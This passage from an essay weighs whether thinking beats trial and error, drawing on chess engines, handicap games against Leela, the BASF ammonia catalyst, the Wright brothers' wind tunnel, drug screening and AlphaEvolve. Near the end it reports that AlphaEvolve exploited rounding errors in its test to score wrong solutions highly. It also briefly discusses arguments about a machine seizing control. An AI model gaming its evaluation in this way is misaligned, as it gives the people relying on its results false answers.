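Chess and Go have many levels of skill, which makes it worthwhile to search for better strategies, and their other features make the search easier. A problem can lack some of these features and still reward good thinking. Poker players hide their cards, for example, but in 2017 a program beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Expensive trials can even make judgement more valuable. An engineer who can build only one pump has to rely on judgement to choose among 10,000 possible designs, but wouldn't need it if she could build and test them all for free.

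### Structure and feedback

In 1973 Herbert Simon described the kind of problem that suits a computer. As Roitblat (2025) explains in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, a well-structured problem has a definite test for solutions, a space of possible states that includes the starting point and the goal, and a set of moves that lead from one state to another. Chess and Go fit this description very well. An ill-structured problem lacks some or all of these. For instance, planners in Venice could respond to the rising sea by raising the city, building barriers at the entrance to the lagoon, or trying to reduce carbon emissions. They have to decide which problem they are solving before they can compare solutions, and they may be unable to tell afterwards how well the chosen one worked.

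Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague. An architect may start with little more than a client's wishes and a budget, but then settles questions one by one, such as the number of floors, and so turns the task into a series of smaller problems with clear tests. Much of this is done by thinking, so thinking can help even with a problem that lacks structure at the start.

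A better description of a problem can also remove the need to search. Roitblat asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chequered board when two opposite corners are removed. A full board allows more than 12 million arrangements of dominoes, so trial and error would be tedious. But every domino covers one light and one dark square, and the two missing corners have the same colour, so no arrangement can work on this board or on a larger one of the same kind.

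The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a related distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, people get quick and accurate feedback and improve with experience. In a wicked one, the feedback is late, missing or misleading. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for detecting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues, and many of them did fall ill, because the doctor's unwashed hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. More practice would only have increased the doctor's confidence. Asking where the feedback came from could have helped, for example by examining some patients without touching them. Because experience can mislead people in wicked environments, they have reason to think harder about the evidence.

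### How an engine chooses a move

A chess program, or engine, starts from the current position and goes through each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, building a game tree. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, ways for each side to make its next two moves. The engine works backwards from the ends of the branches, and at each position it picks the best move for whichever player's turn it is, until it reaches its own next move.

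The engine can skip most of the branches. Suppose it has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead after the best reply. It then looks at move B and finds a reply that wins its knight. It doesn't need to examine the other replies to B, because the opponent can already make B worse than A. This method, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the final choice. If the engine looks at the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only about 2,450 of the 1.5 million positions.

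The tree is still far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the engine has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning. Programmers used to write the rules for this estimate by hand, for example by giving a queen nine points and a knight three. Modern engines use a neural network trained on millions of positions. A better estimate has the same effect as a higher $r$ in the pump example.

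AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, also uses a network to decide where to look. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability of being best, and the position a value between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. The search then adds one position at a time to the tree. At each branching point it follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

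$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

- $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions that the search has reached so far through move $a$.
- $P(a)$ is the probability that the network gave the move at first sight.
- $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $N$ is the total for all moves.
- $c$ is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is.

The first term favours moves that have gone well, and the second favours promising moves the search has barely tried. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.4 and 79 visits, so its score is 0.55. Move B has an average of 0.3 and a probability of 0.3 but only 4 visits, so it scores 0.9 and the search tries it next. If eight more visits leave B's average at 0.3, its score drops to about 0.54 and the search goes back to A. At the end, the engine plays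 the move with the most visits.

The network learns by repeating a loop:

1. It starts with random settings and plays against itself, running a search before every move.
2. At the end of each game, the program records who won.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its values come closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network plays more games, and the loop begins again.

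This works because a search usually finds better moves than the network picks without searching. The network then learns to predict the search's results, which improves the next search. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the leading chess engine, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, although AlphaZero ran on much more specialised hardware.

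Volunteers later used the same method to build an open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero* reports that in 2018 Leela had played more than 4.6 million games against itself and was already about as strong as a grandmaster, the highest title in chess.

People could run the loop millions of times only because chess and Go have known rules and a clear result, can be restarted at will, and take little computation to simulate. The tree is also more useful when replies are more predictable. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that elaborate plans of moves and countermoves are far less useful in the real world, which is too chaotic to foresee the branches. Their objection is to looking many steps ahead, but search and selection can also mean comparing many options for a single step, as the engineer does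 with the pumps.

### Headroom

Headroom, the distance between the best present performance and the best possible one, limits what better thinking can add. Chess players measure differences in skill with the Elo rating. If player A has the rating $R_A$ and player B has the rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A rating lead of 200 points raises the expected score to 0.76, a lead of 400 to 0.91, and a lead of 800 to 0.99. Beginners have ratings below about 800, experts above 2000, and the best humans a little above 2800. An expert will therefore beat a beginner almost every time, and lose to the world champion almost as often.

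A player with an expected score of 0.99 can still lose. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) presents a game in which a young Thai player defeated Andrey Esipenko, one of the world's top grandmasters. Top grandmasters are usually rated near 2700, so the gap was probably about 800 points.

Tic-tac-toe leaves almost no room for greater intelligence to help. A child can learn to play it perfectly, and even an infinitely intelligent opponent could then do no better than draw. If few important problems are left for thinking to solve, as the sceptic suspects, then people must already do most important things about as well as that child plays tic-tac-toe.

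Chess left a great deal of room for improvement beyond the best humans, and engines have not used it all up. One post in Blass (2026), *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a forum thread about the leading engine championship, lists six finals in a row that Leela lost, with scores between 41.5 and 48 out of 100. The lowest score corresponds to a gap of about 60 Elo points between two engines that no human can match. But the organisers start the games from unbalanced positions because the best engines would otherwise draw nearly all of them, so these engines may not be far from the best possible play. Human champions could not tell how much better than them it was possible to play, so an expert's feeling that a field has little left to discover is weak evidence about how much room for improvement remains.

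### Can a handicap cancel intelligence?

Perhaps engines win only because both sides start equal. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He says that we judge the power of intelligence from situations in which everything else is the same, and that intelligence often matters little once other things vary. If a machine a hundred times cleverer than any human had to play chess with only its king and pawns, he argues, even a casual player would easily beat it. In the strategy game StarCraft, he thinks great human players could probably win consistently if the machine had to start 30 seconds late.

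Hoel is surely right about the game in which the machine has only its king and pawns. But he calls such differences small asymmetries, even though the machine has lost a queen, two rooks, two bishops and two knights, together worth 31 pawns on the traditional scale. For StarCraft, he gives an estimate but no results.

Leela's developers have tested milder handicaps. Since 2024, versions of the engine have played on Lichess without a knight, a rook or the queen, which chess players call giving odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes the first matches. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara, with a knight more than Leela, beat it 7–3. The developers then retrained the network on games in which it was a knight down against an engine that imitated strong humans, as Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. In December the grandmaster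 Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, faced the new version with the same handicap. The engine had become much better at playing a knight down. In games with 3 minutes per player plus 2 seconds per move, Navara had scored 4.5 points out of 6, while Liang scored 2 out of 10.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run these versions, reported many of the later results on a chess forum. He did so in exchanges with Blass in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) and with a user called Father in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025). Others come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In the table, 3+2 means 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move.

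| Date | Grandmaster | Leela plays without | Time | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | mostly 3+2 | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | mostly 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
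| March 2025 | Alexei Sarana | knight | 3+1 | 12.5–0.5 |
| By July 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | a few minutes | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| By July 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | queen | about a minute | drawn match |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen (human gives up a knight) | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Caruana was number two in the world when he lost. Xiong won $300 for being the first titled player to finish ahead, after several other grandmasters had failed. But Levy Rozman, an international master (one title below grandmaster), beat Leela 3–2 with an extra queen and a slower time control of five minutes plus three seconds a move.

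*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, a post by Leela's developers, explains that extra time helps the weaker player, here the human, much more than the one giving odds. A later post in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* put the rating a human needs to break even when Leela plays without its queen at about 2350 with three minutes plus two seconds a move, and about 2550 with one minute plus one second a move. With one minute and no added seconds, breaking even took a player of Nakamura's strength.

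Slow games don't remove Leela's advantage altogether. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which Leela started without a rook against 17 players, none of them a grandmaster, who each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at the speed of a fast game. It avoided exchanges and kept positions complicated until its opponents made mistakes. From these results, the developers estimate that in slow chess Leela would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 if it starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight.

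Most of these were informal online games, and in the fastest ones mouse speed matters too. Still, they clearly show that skill can make up for a substantial material disadvantage, and that how much depends on the skill gap and the time available. Hoel's example therefore supports the claim that intelligence is very useful but not all-powerful, and gives little support to his conclusion that it is often unimportant.

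Hoel also compares a lone machine that tries to conquer the world with a StarCraft player who has a single worker against an opponent whose bases cover the map. If that were the true balance of resources, cleverness might well fail. But we can't learn from chess whether it is, because the rules fix what each side starts with, and neither player can earn money, recruit allies or choose a different contest. One of Hoel's readers objected that people might simply hand control to a machine because it made better decisions.

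### Do clever people win at chess?

The sceptic treats chess and Go as the obvious cases where intelligence is useful. If intelligence mattered most in these games, people who score high on intelligence tests should be much better at them than everyone else.

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The average correlation between chess skill and four broad mental abilities was 0.24, so each ability accounted on average for about 6 per cent of the differences in skill. A 2018 correction lowered the average correlation to 0.22. The correlations for reasoning about new problems and short-term memory remained statistically significant, but those for acquired knowledge and mental speed did not.

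A correlation of 0.22 is modest. The Elo scale was designed for a standard deviation of 200 points, so someone one standard deviation above average in cognitive ability would be about 44 points stronger on average, with an expected score of 0.56 against an average player. In the original analysis, the correlation with reasoning was 0.32 among unrated players but 0.14 among rated players, and 0.32 among young people but 0.11 among adults. One explanation is that cognitive ability matters most while people are learning, and accumulated knowledge of chess matters more afterwards.

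There are other explanations for the weak correlation. The rated players differed less in skill than chess players in general, and a narrow range makes any correlation look smaller. All the adults had ratings and most of the young people did not, so the studies can't separate the effect of age from that of skill. The researchers also measured skill by ratings in one group and mostly by chess puzzles in the other. A weak correlation doesn't mean that chess requires little thinking, because correlations don't reflect reasoning ability that all the players share.

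The findings count against the idea that differences in intelligence matter most in games, especially since Burgoyne and colleagues cite earlier research in which mental ability was the best single predictor of performance at work and school.

Chess might still be good training for the mind. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of mental ability. But clever people may be more likely to take up the game and stay with it, so the researchers turned to experiments in which children received chess lessons. *Your move* puts this evidence at 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who learned chess and 2,433 who did not. The chess groups did better by 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy.

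*Your move* presents this average as a sign that chess skills transfer to school subjects. Sala and Gobet disagree, because nearly all the studies compared chess lessons with no special activity. Children may improve because something new excites them or because adults expect them to. Only one study gave the other children an alternative activity, and it found an advantage for chess of 0.10 standard deviations. One study isn't conclusive, but research on music lessons shows a similar pattern. The benefit of music lessons was 0.25 standard deviations compared with no special activity, but only 0.03 compared with another activity.

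Sala and Gobet think that whether a skill transfers from one task to another depends on what the tasks have in common. A chess expert recognises tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, and this knowledge doesn't help with algebra. Their results concern ordinary children and fairly short courses, but they give little reason to expect that someone who gets better at chess will get better at anything else.

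Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a program in which a small language model reads the output of a chess network taken from Leela, then writes out a move and the reasons for it. Queen is rated 2697. Without the chess network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Nearly all of Queen's skill at chess therefore comes from a part that can do nothing else, though a larger language model might do much better on its own.

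The victories of chess and Go engines show how powerful search is when the rules are known, trials take almost no time or money, and every game has a clear result. They are poor evidence that machines will soon outthink people at everything or that thinking is useful only in games.

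## Invention by trial and error and invention by thought

An engineer can make a good pump by understanding how water flows, or by building many pumps and keeping whichever works best. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all real gains in knowledge, including creative ideas, come from this kind of trial and error, which he called blind variation and selective retention. It requires a source of new variants, a consistent way of choosing among them, and a way of preserving the ones selected so that the next round can start from them.

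Campbell's theory leaves more room for intelligence than the word "blind" suggests. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, applied the theory to engineering in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). As McCarty (2003) explains in *the blind man's knowing*, Vincenti calls a variation blind when the engineer lacks adequate guidance, so a blind variation need not be random. An engineer may have good reasons to try a curved wing and still not know which curve will work.

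Blind variation and selective retention is therefore a kind of search and selection, and the dispute is about the extent to which thought improves the search. In the pump model, thought can improve the pool of designs, widen its spread $s$, raise the accuracy of judgement $r$, or lead to a test that uses fewer resources, so that a larger number of designs $n$ can be tried.

Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, tried to measure blindness. He gave each idea three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability $p$ that the person would think of it at once, its usefulness $u$, and the person's prior knowledge $v$ of that usefulness. The idea's creativity is $(1-p) \times u \times (1-v)$. A useful idea that was obvious and whose value the person already knew ($p = v = 0.9$, $u = 1$) scores 0.01, while an equally useful idea that was unlikely to come to mind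 and whose value the person barely knew ($p = v = 0.1$) scores 0.81. Creative ideas must be fairly blind by this measure, because the formula lowers an idea's score when the person could foresee its usefulness. The formula therefore can't show that foresight is useless to an inventor, who usually cares about $u$ and would like to know it in advance.

Gabora (2013) rejects the comparison with natural selection. When Picasso was sketching *Guernica*, each sketch changed the standard by which he judged the next, so the sketches did not compete as animals of one generation do. This is a good objection to the biological analogy, but a person can still search and select while revising both the candidates and the standard. *The Principle of Blind Variation* defends Campbell by arguing that any foresight people use in a search comes from earlier trial and error. Perhaps it does, but an engineer who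 has learned from old failures need not repeat them, and so can find a good pump in fewer attempts.

### A catalyst for ammonia

The search for a way to make ammonia, the starting material for nitrogen fertiliser, is often told as a triumph of trial and error. Air is mostly nitrogen, but the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule are bonded so strongly that it hardly reacts with hydrogen unless a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, helps to break the bond. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a small apparatus that made ammonia continuously under high pressure, with osmium as the catalyst. The German company BASF wanted to do the same on an industrial scale, but the world's supply of osmium at the time was only 80 kilograms, according to *Reactions at Surfaces* (Ertl, 2007). Uranium also worked, but oxygen and water ruined it.

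Alwin Mittasch led the search for a replacement. Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, reports that Mittasch's laboratory could test 50 to 100 materials a week. Carl Bosch, who ran the whole project, recalls in *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932) that 24 small test ovens ran day and night for years, and that the number of tests eventually reached 20,000. Johnson gives 20,000 as the number of materials, but the team presumably tested many of them more than once. The team chose iron with small amounts of aluminium oxide and potassium. According to Ertl, almost all ammonia plants still used a catalyst of this type in 2007.

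The chemists could not predict which additives would help. *Catalytic agent for use in producing ammonia*, a patent by Bosch, Mittasch and colleagues, lists 11 elements that poison iron as a catalyst, such as sulphur and arsenic, and about 30 that improve it, which it calls promoters. As little as 0.2 per cent of aluminium oxide could raise the yield considerably. The patent gives several possible reasons for the effect without committing to any of them. But a later patent, *Ammonia synthesis process and catalyst*, reports that very few of the proposed promoters bring any practical benefit when added singly to pure iron.

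But theory guided the search. Haber and his rival Walther Nernst had worked out how much ammonia the gases could yield at each temperature and pressure. Heat speeds up the reaction but also breaks ammonia down, so the chemists knew they needed high pressure and a catalyst that worked at moderate temperatures. Mittasch also had a hypothesis about the catalyst. According to Beer's *Mittasch, Alwin*, he expected the metal to combine briefly with nitrogen, and remembered from earlier work that metals do this best in the presence of certain stable oxides. That gave him a reason to test mixtures, though other chemists had mostly tested pure metals.

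Suppose someone without this knowledge had to choose a main metal and two additives from 80 elements, and try each additive in five different amounts. That makes about 6.2 million recipes, which would take almost 1,200 years to test at 100 a week. A chemist who considers only ten metals and 20 oxides has 47,500 recipes, which would take about nine years. If the chemist tries one additive at a time and builds on whatever helps, the first round has only 1,000 recipes and takes ten weeks. These numbers are illustrative, and a guesser would finish sooner if many recipes worked. But a few correct ideas can shorten the search far more than adding ovens would.

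The dates also suggest that the basic idea came fairly early. Bosch quotes a German patent from April 1910, about 42 weeks after Haber's demonstration, that already describes iron with additives. Even at 100 materials a week, the laboratory could have tested only about 4,200 in that time, so most of the 20,000 tests probably went into improving a recipe that already worked. According to the patent, the additive forms a fine skeleton inside the iron and keeps its surface from deteriorating. Almost a century later, Ertl gave a similar account, in which a framework of aluminium oxide stops the tiny iron particles from fusing.

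Existing knowledge also misled people. The BASF patent cites experiments by Haber, Nernst and others that had led chemists to conclude that ordinary iron would never make ammonia on a practical scale. A chemist who trusted the literature would have ruled out iron. Mittasch's team kept testing and found that a material from a Swedish iron ore worked well. Haber wrote to BASF's board in 1910 that impure iron now worked, though he had tried pure iron hundreds of times.

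A full explanation took much longer. In 1974 Paul Emmett, a pioneer of the field, said it was still unclear whether nitrogen reacts on the iron as whole molecules or as separate atoms. Ertl and his colleagues settled this by studying flat, clean iron crystals, and then used the results to calculate the yield of real ammonia plants fairly accurately. Stockholm University's *The Reaction Mechanism for Catalytic Ammonia Production Experimentally Determined* (2024) reports the first measurements of the catalyst's surface during the reaction under production-like conditions. Researchers were still working out exactly how the promoters act when the Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) came out. Mittasch needed far less understanding than this, only enough to decide what to test next.

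BASF solved its other major problem by thought after a broad search had failed. The first large steel reaction tubes burst after 80 hours. Bosch suspected that nitrogen was making the steel brittle, but chemical analysis found none. He had trained as a metallurgist, so he examined the metal under a microscope and saw that hydrogen had got into it and removed the carbon that gave it strength. His team tested every suitable metal they could think of as a protective lining, but hydrogen destroyed each one or passed through it.

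Bosch then considered the two jobs of the tube's wall, which were to hold the pressure and to keep the gas in. If separate parts did these jobs, the damage would no longer matter. He put a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong jacket and drilled small holes in the jacket. The lining could turn brittle without cracking because the jacket supported it, and any hydrogen that seeped through the lining escaped by the holes before it could attack the jacket. The first test converter worked. Testing metals for resistance to hydrogen would never have led to this solution, because it did not require a hydrogen-proof metal.

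### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, built a full-size glider in 1900 and another in 1901. NASA reports that the second produced only a third of the lift that they had predicted. They had used a standard formula:

$$L = k \times S \times V^2 \times C$$

Here $L$ is the lift, $S$ the area of the wing, $V$ the speed of the air, and $C$ a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The constant $k$, named after the engineer John Smeaton, was thought to be 0.005. The Wrights took $C$ from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal.

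They concluded from their own flights that $k$ was closer to 0.0033. This reduced the predicted lift by a third, but it was still twice what they had measured. To find out what else was wrong, they fixed a small model wing and a flat plate to a bicycle wheel and rode through Dayton to create a wind. The results again disagreed with the tables, but the conditions in the street were hard to control. So in the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end and a balance inside to measure the force on a model.

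The National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901* says that the Wright brothers tested more than 200 surfaces in about two months, including single, double and triple wings, and one wing behind another, at angles from 2 to 45 degrees. The models included squares, ellipses and half circles, and much of the testing was blind in Vincenti's sense, because the brothers had no theory for predicting which shapes would do best. But according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the first 200 or so shapes served mainly to check and perfect the tunnel, and the formal tests used only 38 models. NASA puts the number at about 30 and explains that the brothers changed only one feature from one model to the next, so any difference in lift or drag had to come from that feature.

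The formula let them skip many tests. Once they knew $C$ for a certain shape at a certain angle, they could calculate the lift for any size and speed. Changing one feature at a time saved even more tests. Five features with five possible values each give 3,125 different wings, but starting from one wing and varying each feature separately takes only 21 models.

A pure guesser would have had to build and fly a full-size glider to test each shape. At the Wrights' rate of one a year, 38 shapes would have taken 38 years, with a risk of death in each. In the pump model, someone who flies two gliders and keeps the better one can expect a gain of 0.56 $s$, while someone who picks the best of 38 models can expect about 1.3 $s$, even if the correlation between models and real wings is only 0.6. The brothers arrived at the tunnel itself through search and selection, by looking for a better way to test.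 Each trial in the tunnel took so much less time and risk that they could run many more.

The brothers also learned, to their surprise, that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct and Smeaton's constant was at fault, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The rest of the shortfall probably arose because their wing was a different shape from the one Lilienthal had measured. Their 1902 glider overcame the problems of the first two, and they used the same data to design the propellers for their powered aeroplane of 1903. The Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, a website about the brothers, credits them with being the first to check laboratory measurements against an aircraft in flight. This check gave them grounds to trust a six-inch model wing. In terms of this report's model, they learned that $r$ was high.

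### When the parts interact

Varying one feature at a time works only if each feature affects the result more or less separately. If a deep curve helps long wings but harms short ones, someone who tests curves only on short wings will reject deep curves and miss the best design. In such cases an inventor needs either a great many trials or some understanding of how the features affect one another.

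Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson (2004) tested this idea in *Science as a map in technological search*, using about 17,000 patents that the United States granted in May and June 1990. They treated each invention as a combination of components, identified from the patent office's technical subclasses. If earlier inventors had rarely managed to combine a component with a variety of others, Fleming and Sorenson took it to be strongly coupled, meaning that a change in one part would probably upset the rest. They took references to scientific publications as a sign that the inventor had used science, and citations from later patents as a sign that the invention was useful.

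Science helped most when an invention's components were strongly coupled. When they were nearly independent, patents that drew on science did little or no better than others. Fleming and Sorenson compare science to a map that leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, keeps them away from hopeless ones and encourages them to continue after early failures. Such guidance adds little when inventors can reach the best design by making one improvement after another.

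These are correlations, and a company that reads scientific papers may also have better engineers and more money. But those advantages should help with simple inventions too, so they don't easily explain why the benefit depended on coupling. Inventors who had some science to draw on gained the most from it on tangled problems, contrary to the common view that such problems are too tangled for thinking to help. Often, though, the science doesn't exist yet. The ingredients in Mittasch's mixtures interacted strongly, and Ertl's results would have helped him enormously, but he had to rely on a hunch about oxides and on tests in 24 ovens.

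### A wheel that improved without being understood

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found that people can improve a design without learning why it works better (*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*). Participants had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. The wheel goes faster if the weights are near the hub, and if they are balanced unevenly so that it gets a push at the start.

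The participants formed 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts and saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. The average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour at the beginning of the chains to about 146 at the end. After their attempts, participants looked at pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster. The last people in the chains predicted no better than the first, although their own wheels were faster.

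In another 14 chains, each person could also write a theory for the next person. This made no noticeable difference to the speed of the wheels. Most people wrote about only one of the two effects, and those who inherited such a theory understood that effect better and the other one worse. They also tried a narrower range of wheels. In the model, a half-right theory can reduce $s$, much as the early verdict on iron might have done at BASF if Mittasch had believed it.

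Some psychologists think that improvement of this kind depends on technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects act on one another. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment and found that people's understanding of the wheel increased along with its speed. The two results conflict on whether understanding usually grows as a design improves. A test with pairs of wheels may miss practical knowledge that people can use but can't apply to unfamiliar examples.

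Even if Derex and colleagues are right about the wheel, it was easy to improve without understanding. It had four moving parts, and each attempt took less than a minute and gave an exact speed. A small change in the weights usually makes a small change in the speed, so people who copied the faster wheel and adjusted it slightly would tend to make progress. No one tested a chain of purely random changes, which would have shown how much the participants' imperfect ideas contributed. The experiment refutes the claim that every improvement requires an explanation. Its larger purpose was to support the theory that culture explains much of the human success that people credit to intelligence, and a single wheel is a small part of the evidence for that theory.

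### More candidates or a better test

Drug companies face the choice between $r$ and $n$ on a huge scale. They can't give thousands of untried compounds to patients, so they test the compounds on substitutes, such as a protein in a dish or a sick mouse, and hope that the results predict what will happen in people. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, call the correlation between a test's results and the outcomes in people the test's predictive validity, which is the same quantity as $r$.

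Scannell and Bosley's model gives each compound a true value in patients and a score on the screening test, and the company continues with the compounds that score above a threshold. They then calculate how often the company's choices are right. When good compounds are rare, a change of only 0.1 in predictive validity can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds tested. They point out that many people in the industry would regard a difference of 0.1 as small or impossible to measure.

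The pump formula gives a similar result. A company with $r = 0.6$ needs to screen only about 900 compounds to do as well as one that screens 10,000 with $r = 0.5$, while a company with $r = 0.4$ needs to screen nearly 800,000. If a compound has to be at least 4 $s$ better than average to work as a drug, only about one in 30,000 will work. The best-scoring compound of 10,000 then has about a 0.9 per cent chance of working with $r = 0.5$ and a 2 per cent chance with $r = 0.6$. The company with $r = 0.5$ would have to screen 100,000 compounds to reach 2 per cent without improving its test.

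Scannell and Bosley use the model to suggest why new drugs became so much more expensive while the tools for finding them improved. Companies became very good at testing compounds quickly, but perhaps on worse models of disease. The best tests fall out of use once they lead to good treatments, because nobody needs to keep searching for a drug that already exists. The remaining diseases are those for which the available tests predict badly. Scannell and Bosley call this a hypothesis, and it is hard to check because a company learns the true $r$ of its test only after many drugs have succeeded or failed in patients.

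If they are right, a sceptic can't attribute the losses from bad choices to slow trials alone. People develop a better test by understanding the disease better or noticing that the mouse lacks the feature that matters. But that understanding may require years of experiments, so the model doesn't show that a clever person could reach it by thought alone.

### Machines that propose

Chemists now use computer models to decide which experiments to run. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Fast Learning Collaboration with BasCat leads to Discovery of a New Catalytic Promoter* (2024) describes a search for a catalyst that turns propane into propylene, a raw material for plastics. The researchers found one in a few weeks, with fewer than 100 experiments, and it rivals catalysts that took decades of research.

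A team at the University of New South Wales did something similar with a newer process for making ammonia, meant to avoid fossil fuels. According to New Atlas, the chemists chose 13 metals that earlier studies had found to have useful properties. The metals can form more than 8,000 combinations. ESD News' *Researchers use AI to make green ammonia even greener* reports that a machine-learning system narrowed these to 28 for laboratory testing, and that the best, a mixture of iron, bismuth, nickel, tin and zinc, produced ammonia seven times as fast as before. Bismuth, tin and zinc are on BASF's list of poisons, so a chemist who applied that list to the new process would have rejected them.

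It is unclear how much the system contributed. If the researchers had tested 28 combinations at random, the best would on average have been in the top 3 or 4 per cent of all combinations. The sevenfold improvement could be far rarer than that, or fairly common among mixtures of metals that experts had already picked. Testing another 28 combinations, chosen at random, would have helped to settle this.

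Lehman, Gordon and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison with computer programs in *Evolution through Large Models*. They put between one and five errors into a short working program and tried to repair it with a single edit. Some edits were random, as in traditional methods of evolving programs, and others came from a language model trained on changes made by human programmers. The success rate of random edits fell exponentially with the number of errors, reaching zero at five. The language model did about as well with four errors as with one, and noticeably worse only with five.

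Random edits fail because they must fix all five errors at once. If one edit in 100 fixes a given error, and the errors are independent, only one in 10 billion fixes all five. If the test showed when a program had one error fewer, a random searcher could fix the errors one by one in any order and would need only about 230 edits on average. Informed proposals are therefore most valuable when there is no reward for partial success. The comparison is clean because only the quality of the proposals varied, but repairing a tiny program is much simpler than inventing a new one.

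AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the method to real problems. A person supplies a first program and an automatic test that gives any program a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the better programs from its records.
2. It shows them, with their scores, to a language model and asks for changes.
3. It runs the new programs through the test.
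4. It stores them with their scores, so that later rounds can build on the best.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that their system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters and beat it in about a fifth.

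The developers also removed parts of the system one at a time. It did worse when the language model always started from the original program instead of the best ones so far, which shows the value of keeping what works. It also did worse when they left background information about the problem out of the request, and when they used only a small language model. These two results show the value of knowledge. None of these versions made random changes, so the tests only compare better-informed proposals with less informed ones.

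Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) doubt that the evolutionary part matters so much. In *Simple Baselines Are Competitive with Code Evolution*, they found that much simpler methods, such as asking a language model for many separate programs and keeping the best, matched or beat code-evolution systems. For the mathematical problems, the results depended mainly on how an expert had described the space of possible solutions and on the knowledge in the request. This is evidence that much of the success comes from thought, whether by the person who frames the problem or by the model that proposes solutions, rather than from the particular method of selection.

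In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reached a compatible conclusion. A good hint from an expert nearly always improved the result. They also found that the system readily exploited mistakes in the test, for example by using rounding errors to get a high score for a wrong solution. Generating more candidates makes this worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that scores well. The mathematicians had to notice the false solutions and write a stricter test before the search was useful.

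## Whether experiments, materials and time hold science back more than thinking does

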